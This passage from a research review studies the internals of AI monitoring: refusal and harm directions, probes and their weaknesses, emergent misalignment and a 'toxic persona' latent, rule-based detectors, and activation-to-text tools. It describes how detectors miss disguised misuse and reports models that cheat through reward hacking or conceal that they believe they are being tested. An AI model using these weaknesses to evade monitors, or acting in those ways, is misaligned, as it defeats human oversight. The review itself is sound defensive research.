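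Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction may vary from one risk category to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. We would expect this if harmful requests differ in content but get the same kind of reply. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise finds that categories of harm share some of the latents behind refusal. But refusal isn't perfectly uniform. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* describes one dominant refusal direction in Llama 3 8B and several smaller ones for features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 refusal directions and finds that they produce different types of refusal, some of which cite the model's inability to act.

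A model whose refusal has been bypassed still has to write the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights this depends on. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models, estimated how much each weight contributed to them, and set the most important weights to zero, except those that ordinary tasks also needed. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks and left most other abilities largely intact.

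Removing the weights identified from one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For instance, removing those identified from malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. So models produce harmful answers partly through weights shared across kinds of harm, even if the way they recognise harm is more specific to each kind.

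That broad component seems to come partly from safety training. Safety-trained models showed a clearer separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities than models without that training. In OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, the separation grew gradually, especially once training began to use preferences between answers. The tests covered kinds of harm that developers already train models to refuse. Other kinds, such as slightly wrong medical advice, might not depend on the same weights.

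### General and specific detectors of harmful requests

If recognition differs between categories, a separate probe for each might work better than a general one. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B for categories such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of all 55 probe directions, which suggests that the model represents the categories in nearly the same way.

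But this measure can hide differences between categories. Suppose every probe direction consists of 5 units along a shared direction and 1 unit along a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. The shared direction then accounts for 96% of the total, although each category still has a part that no other category has. The shared part also may not represent harm. Every probe contrasted harmful questions with ordinary instructions from one dataset, so they could all have learned the difference in style between the two sources. With only ten prompts per category, the probes also picked up unrelated cues. The ten words that most strongly activated the weapons probe included "the" and "Halifax" as well as "terrorism".

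The probes were right 65% of the time on new data when combined into one detector, compared with 90% for individual probes on data like their training set. Shah and colleagues didn't compare the combined detector with one general probe trained on the same examples, so we can't tell whether using narrow probes helped.

In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace tracked seven categories of harmful requests across the training of OLMo 3 7B. Violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs formed a fairly tight group, privacy violations were the outlier, and the categories never merged into one direction. Some of this geometry was present almost from the start of training, before the model could have learned what any of the requests meant. The directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9 at that stage, but this dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 when another model rewrote the test requests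 in different words. Much of the early performance therefore depended on vocabulary rather than knowledge of harm.

General probes also depend on such cues. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that their accuracy is above 98% on familiar data but falls by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

The hardest test, which resembles the chemistry question, comes from *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026). Schwarz used language models to help write and check 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for something harmful and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. For each of five models, he trained a general probe on ordinary harmful and harmless requests and set a threshold meant to catch 95% of harmful requests. He then applied the probe and threshold unchanged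 to the main set of 70 pairs.

| Measure | Result across the five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary harmful and harmless requests | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC on the matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | 83–93% |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–100% |
| Harmless partners blocked | 69–99% |

A probe can rank most pairs correctly and still have no single usable threshold. Suppose it scores a harmful chemistry request at 0.9 and its harmless partner at 0.8, while a request for an insult scores 0.4 and its harmless partner 0.3. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but a threshold low enough to catch the insult also blocks the harmless chemistry request, and the AUROC across all four requests is only 0.75. Topic affects the score more than purpose does. In this example, separate thresholds for chemistry and insults would solve the problem, which is an argument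 for a middle level of abstraction even if the direction is general.

Other classifiers trained on the same general data blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. When Schwarz trained on matched pairs instead, the probes made the distinction in all three models he tried. So the activations contained the information, but the probe trained on general data had learned something easier to detect. But no probe can recover facts missing from the conversation, such as whether the investigation was authorised.

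Updating a model can also turn its harm direction, which may make existing probes less reliable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that general probes kept a similar AUROC on successors of the models they were trained on, even though the harm direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. In Gemma 3, Llorente-Saguer found that chat training turned the direction by 73 degrees. At a 1% false alarm rate, the old direction then detected 18% of harmful requests, while a newly fitted one detected 75%.

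### Latents and probes on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that detectors of harmful intent built from a few sparse autoencoder latents did worse than linear probes on prompts with new jailbreaks. They had trained both on prompts with other jailbreaks, to test whether sparse autoencoders could avoid the problem with vocabulary. If a dictionary has a latent for harmful intent, a detector built from a few latents should have less opportunity to use accidental cues than a probe with access to the whole activation. The linear probes, however, performed very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

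Absorption may be one reason for the failure, since it could leave gaps in a latent for harmful intent. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that evaluations of sparse autoencoders have mostly used clean labels and test data close to the training data, which could understate the autoencoders' practical value. That objection is weaker here because the DeepMind test deliberately used unfamiliar jailbreaks.

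Linear probes can succeed on new jailbreaks and fail on matched pairs because the two tests vary different things. A new jailbreak changes how a request is presented but usually leaves the harmful topic in place, so a probe that responds to dangerous topics can still do well. Matched pairs keep the topic and change the purpose, so the same probe does badly. It would be useful to test detectors built from latents on matched pairs too, because a latent for purpose, if one exists, would be most likely to help there.

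### From bad advice to a bad character

A model can also become harmful regardless of what the user asks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's code had security holes that the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers and tested them on 44 prompts meant to reveal malicious or unethical intentions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested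 robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers had this kind of effect in all eight subjects, while training on correct answers did not have it in any of them.

They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers.

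The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona latent, fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its average activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison.

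The toxic persona latent is the clearest success for a broad safety-relevant latent, but it represents a fairly specific type of character with broad effects on behaviour, rather than harm in general. Turning it up produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Several of the other ten latents also concern sarcasm, and different training sets activated different mixtures of them. Like the deceptive personas that Al Zami and colleagues used to detect lies, a latent of this kind might also respond to how something is said.

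The latent may be more useful for checking a whole model after training. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in the training data, its activation rose with only 5% bad data, even though the 44 prompts still revealed no misalignment at that level. Visible misalignment began at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which showed no misalignment on the 44 prompts but had become more deceptive. The conditions were favourable because the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short round of training.

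### Why the general change wins

A model trained on bad car advice could fit that data by giving bad advice only about cars. Wang and colleagues suggest that it learns something broader because it already represents malicious characters from its original training text. The training rewards only bad car advice, but strengthening such a character to produce it also brings out the character's other habits.

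Suppose the model starts out assigning a probability of 99.89% to playing a careful adviser, 0.1% to playing a malicious character and 0.01% to playing someone who is bad only with cars. The careful adviser gives bad car advice 1% of the time, and the other two give it 90% of the time. After three examples of bad car advice, the probability is about 91% for the malicious character and 9% for the person who is bad with cars. More examples of the same kind can't change the ratio between these two, because both give bad car advice equally often. The malicious character stays ahead only because it was more familiar to the model and so had a higher probability at the start.

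Examples from another subject can separate these characters. If the malicious character gives correct health advice 10% of the time and the others 99%, two correct health answers raise the probability of the character who is bad only with cars to 90%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally update a list of characters, but a result from Wang and colleagues fits this picture well. When they trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of correct health advice, its misaligned answers nearly disappeared. It was still more likely to write insecure code than a model they had repaired with correct code.

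Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned, sometimes describing itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a full set of bad answers, so this result suggests that the model already had a representation of the general behaviour. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment with a very small kind of update to a single weight matrix.

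Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning may weaken the refusal signals that different kinds of harm share, and so damage safety in every area at once. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. With reinforcement learning, the effect was stronger in models without safety training than in models with it.

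Orgad and colleagues tested the general solution more directly in 2026. They identified weights that contribute to emergent misalignment and removed them before fine-tuning. The model could still learn the narrow bad behaviour, but the behaviour spread less to other subjects. In most cases, removing weights identified with one subject also reduced the spread after training on another. This suggests that the narrow and general changes are at least partly separable, and that the general change relies on some of the same weights across subjects. The experiment doesn't show that these weights represent a malicious character. Researchers could test this by checking whether removing the weights also prevents the toxic persona latent from becoming more active during fine-tuning.

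## Choosing the level at which a monitor should look

The operator of a monitor has to pick a level of abstraction, whether or not deception and harm have a natural one. A narrow detector can fit its target closely, but covering many kinds of misconduct then requires many detectors, and their false alarms add up.

### What sixteen narrow detectors cost

Suppose an operator runs one detector for each of the sixteen types of deception on Natarajan and colleagues' list, and each raises a false alarm on 1% of honest replies. If the false alarms are independent, an honest reply gets past all sixteen with probability 0.99¹⁶, or 85.1%. The other 14.9% of honest replies set off at least one alarm. To keep the total at 1%, each detector needs a false alarm rate $f$ for which

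$$(1-f)^{16} = 0.99$$

This gives a false-alarm rate of 0.063%, or one in about 1,600 honest replies. To be 95% confident that a detector meets this rate, the operator would need to test it on about 4,800 honest replies without a false alarm, compared with about 300 for a rate of 1%.

Detectors for related types often flag the same replies, which lowers the total. The table assumes that scores on honest replies follow a normal curve and that every pair of detectors is equally correlated.

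| Correlation between two detectors' scores | Total false alarm rate at 1% each | Rate allowed for each if the total is 1% | Extra separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9% | 0.06% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.08% | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 4% | 0.19% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 |

The middle rows are the most realistic, since the two main groups of probes in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments had average correlations of 0.53 and 0.85. The last column shows how many standard deviations better a narrow detector must separate its own kind of deception than a single broad detector does, to make up for the stricter threshold and catch as many cases.

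In those experiments, picking the best narrow probe for each dataset raises mean AUROC by the equivalent of about 0.48 standard deviations on the same normal curves. That is less than the gain needed in any of the first three rows, but about what four independent detectors would need. A few detectors of middling breadth might therefore do as well as one broad detector, even though sixteen narrow ones would do worse. The conversion is rough, because averages hide large differences between datasets and because one narrow probe sometimes catches a case that another was meant for.

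Narrow detectors do better than a broad one when much of the deception is of kinds unfamiliar to the broad detector. Suppose the broad detector separates familiar kinds from honest replies by 3 standard deviations and unfamiliar kinds by only 0.7. At a 1% false alarm rate, it catches 75% of the familiar cases and 5% of the unfamiliar ones. Sixteen independent narrow detectors that each separate their own kind by 3 standard deviations, with the same total false alarm rate, catch 41% of each kind. They catch more deception overall only if about half or more of it is unfamiliar to the broad detector, and they catch kinds that none of them was built for only by accident.

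### Rules over middle-level elements

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) argues explicitly for a middle level. It describes misuse with 23 "cognitive elements", which are either things a model does, such as making a threat, telling the user to click something, or building trust, or topics it deals with, such as payment tools. It argues that narrower elements make the rules unwieldy, while broader ones bring back the false alarms of general misuse detectors.

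For each element, they had GPT-4.1 write short examples, and they trained on 300 of them. They told the monitored model to think about the element while revising each example, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They then trained a small network to estimate, as the model generates text, the probability that each element is present. In most of their experiments, an element counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation. The rule for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information) is

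$$\text{create content}\ \wedge\ (\text{click}\ \vee\ \text{provide}\ \vee\ \text{personal information})$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Here is how it would treat some invented conversations, assuming that the network detects every element correctly.

| What the model does | Creates content? | Any of the other three? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a fake bank email with a link to click | Yes | Yes | Yes |
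| Writes an article about pruning roses | Yes | No | No |
| Tells the user which button to click to restart a router | No | Yes | No |
| Writes a party invitation with a link to click | Yes | Yes | Yes, falsely |

The invitation sets off the alarm because no part of the rule represents trickery. Mentioning the roses and the router in the same conversation would also set it off.

Requiring elements to occur together still removes many false alarms. If each element wrongly appears in 5% of conversations, independently, at least one of the three alternatives appears in 14% of them, but the whole rule fires on only 0.7%. The requirement also causes some missed detections. If the network finds each element 90% of the time, the rule catches only 81% of phishing messages that contain just one of the alternatives.

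Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine such rules on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using conversations that contained each kind of misuse and, for each rule, 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations not flagged, was 0.96 across the nine rules. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 2%. A classifier trained directly on the nine categories of misuse had a balanced accuracy of 0.92, and its false alarm rates averaged 7% and reached 35% for phishing. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for the middle level.

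On everyday conversations the order reversed, and GAVEL raised more false alarms than the category classifier. The rates were 8.8% against 3% on one general collection, and 0.8% against almost none on another. Nine independent rules that each misfired on 1% of conversations would together reach 8.6%, so the total can be high even if no single rule is bad. The rates also vary between experiments in the paper, and those for the rule on e-commerce scams are 0%, 4% and 14%. An operator whose traffic is mostly ordinary should give more weight to the 8.8% than to the near-zero rates on related subjects.

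GPT-4, reading only the text, did about as well as GAVEL on plain cases of misuse. When the researchers diluted the misuse with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught between 0% and 55% of it, depending on the category, while GAVEL caught at least 86%. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might catch much more of the diluted misuse.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the elements themselves, starting from one concrete misuse at a time. They hope operators will share elements and rules, as security teams already share rules for detecting network attacks. They also built a tool that uses language models to write the elements and rules from a description. On other researchers' test data, the tool's rules caught 76% of phishing requests and 91% to 98% of political and hateful content, but the paper gives no false alarm rates for these tests.

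How much a missing element matters depends on how the rules use it. Four of the nine rules require "create content", so none of those four could fire without it. Losing "go somewhere" would matter much less, because it is only one of several alternatives in two rules about scams.

A rule can also leave out an element that an attacker uses. The rule for tax scams requires a threat and a mention of taxation, so a scammer who offers a refund instead of making a threat would not trigger it. When the researchers told the model playing the scammer to avoid detection, GAVEL's detection rate for tax scams fell from 86% to 71%. GPT-4 caught all of them without the rules. Softer threats would explain the drop, but the results don't show which element was missing.

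None of the 23 elements represents lying. Rules could still help detect deception, because they can express a mismatch between what a model believes and what it says. No single linear probe can find that mismatch when the model stores the two separately. A rule might combine "knows the answer" with "denies knowing it", and the knowledge direction that Al Zami and colleagues found could supply the first part. The closest test in *GAVEL* has a model slip self-promotion into medical advice. A rule that combined building trust with healthcare caught 73% of these conversations, compared with 24% for GPT-4. But the same rule might well flag a hospital's chatbot that honestly reassures a patient.

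### One probe for many kinds, or many latents

With a single probe trained on many kinds of case, false alarms do not add up as they do across separate probes. Such probes can match separate ones on the kinds of lie in their training data, but have had mixed results on new kinds. The Gemini probes are a useful comparison because they target requests for help with cyberattacks, a middle-level category that is narrower than harmful requests and broader than requests for a particular attack.

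Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary requests, short attack requests, attacks that build up over several turns, and harmless questions about security. They tested the probes on new data, including types of input absent from the training set. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests.

| Input | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
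|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short, harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attack requests with known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
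| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's miss rate ranges from 2.4% to 42.5% at one threshold, so an operator would learn little from an average about any particular kind of attack. None of the 16 detectors compared was best on every type of input.

To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare, and because they considered an occasional false alarm on a security question acceptable.

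A team with a dictionary could instead read a group of latents together, which can recover cases that a general latent misses because of absorption. But if any latent in the group can set off the alarm, the false alarms add up again. In one of the dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues tested for absorption, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents. If each of 79 latents misfired independently on 0.1% of texts, an alarm set off by any of them would misfire on 7.6%.

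Fitting a weight to each latent avoids this, but the result is a probe that takes latents as input instead of activations. The probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained on latents did no better on unfamiliar lies than those trained on activations, and small groups of latents did worse than linear probes on new jailbreaks. For now, groups of latents seem more useful for suggesting what to look for than for detecting it.

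### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in words, so nobody has to choose a list of categories in advance. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The user sets the level of abstraction by choosing the question. For the same activation, they can ask whether the speaker is being dishonest, whether the statement is a lie, or whether it is a white lie.

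A "no" from such an oracle is hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what the oracle can report, and describes oracles that miss particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) finds that an oracle's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, so an operator can't rely on that either.

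A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English in place of the list of latents. The text can mention a broad category, a narrow one or both.

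Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The texts revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to these texts did better. Such findings are the method's main attraction for monitoring, since a probe can only find what somebody has thought to label.

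But a natural language autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, not to make true statements. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that about 60 to 80% of an activation's variance survives translation into English and back for three Claude models. Suppose the subject and wording of a reply account for 70% of the variance and the model's intention to deceive accounts for 1%. A text that covers only subject and wording scores 70%, and mentioning the deception raises this to just 71%, so training barely penalizes leaving out the one thing the operator needs to know.

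The texts can also be wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they make false claims about the model's input, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Chalnev in which such texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A text may reliably identify an activation without describing it, as a number plate does a car.

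In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic is pursuing these tools anyway because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may therefore start to miss things. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

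### Monitors in use

Published figures on deployed monitors are scarce, and the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report for the Gemini probes come from test sets, not live traffic. Their most practical result comes from combining a probe with a language model. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the request to the language model when the score is in between. With the language model handling 8% of requests, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every request to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

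In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic published figures for a deployed monitor that reports in text but doesn't read activations. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. So the operator gets both a broad verdict and a narrower category.

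With Claude Fable 5 and a false alarm rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not the share of all misuse that the method catches. Since June 2026, it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. It is less suited to catching deception by the model itself, because a model that deceives the user might deceive the monitor too.

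Probes for misbehaviour by the model are at an earlier stage. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Cheating on a task is narrower than misconduct and broader than any particular trick, so this target is also at a middle level. Goodfire presents the probes as efficient enough for real-time use at scale, but this claim doesn't show that they have been used in a live product.

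### Matching the level to the threat

If the operator knows which threats to expect, a narrow probe or a rule over a few elements is sensible because few detectors are needed. Unknown threats need something that can report what nobody listed, such as a text tool or a person who reads a random sample of conversations. A broad probe helps only if it transfers to new kinds of case, which the operator should test by leaving whole kinds out of its training data. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. It would be hard to cover such a varied list with narrow detectors alone. The institute also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

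**Rarity.** A team that divides 800 labelled cases of deception evenly among sixteen types has only 50 of each. Training on elements can avoid this shortage, because a rare combination may have common parts. Few teams have many transcripts of a model running a tax scam, but examples of threats and of conversations about tax are easy to find or write. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained their network on one element at a time, and it still recognised several in the same stretch of text.

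**The cost of a miss.** Let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that are harmful. Suppose that moving from a broad detector to a narrower set raises the detection rate by $\Delta t$ and the false alarm rate by $\Delta f$. The change is worth making if

$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta t}$$

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the narrower set raises the detection rate from 60% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the right-hand side is about 200. If reviewing a false alarm costs $5, the narrower set is worthwhile when a miss costs more than about $1,000. That threshold rises to about $10,000 if only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. The extra false alarms may be easy to justify when monitoring for help with a biological weapon, but hard to justify when monitoring for white lies.

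**The need for an explanation.** If an alarm leads to a suspended account or a halted agent, someone will have to justify that action. A probe supplies only a score, though a narrow probe's name also gives some indication of the suspected offence. A rule shows which elements were present and which words triggered them. A text tool gives the fullest account, but parts of it may be false, so a reviewer has to check it against the transcript.

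Operators can also combine levels by running detectors in sequence. Suppose the broad detector from the earlier example flags 5% of honest replies and passes everything it flags to the sixteen narrow detectors, each set to a 1% false alarm rate. If all the detectors' errors are independent, the total false alarm rate is about 0.7%. The two stages together catch 68% of familiar kinds of deception, compared with 41% for the narrow detectors alone. But they catch only 13% of the kinds that the broad detector handles badly, because it discards most of those cases before they reach the narrow detectors. An operator mainly worried about those kinds should run the narrow detectors on all replies, even though each then needs a much stricter threshold.
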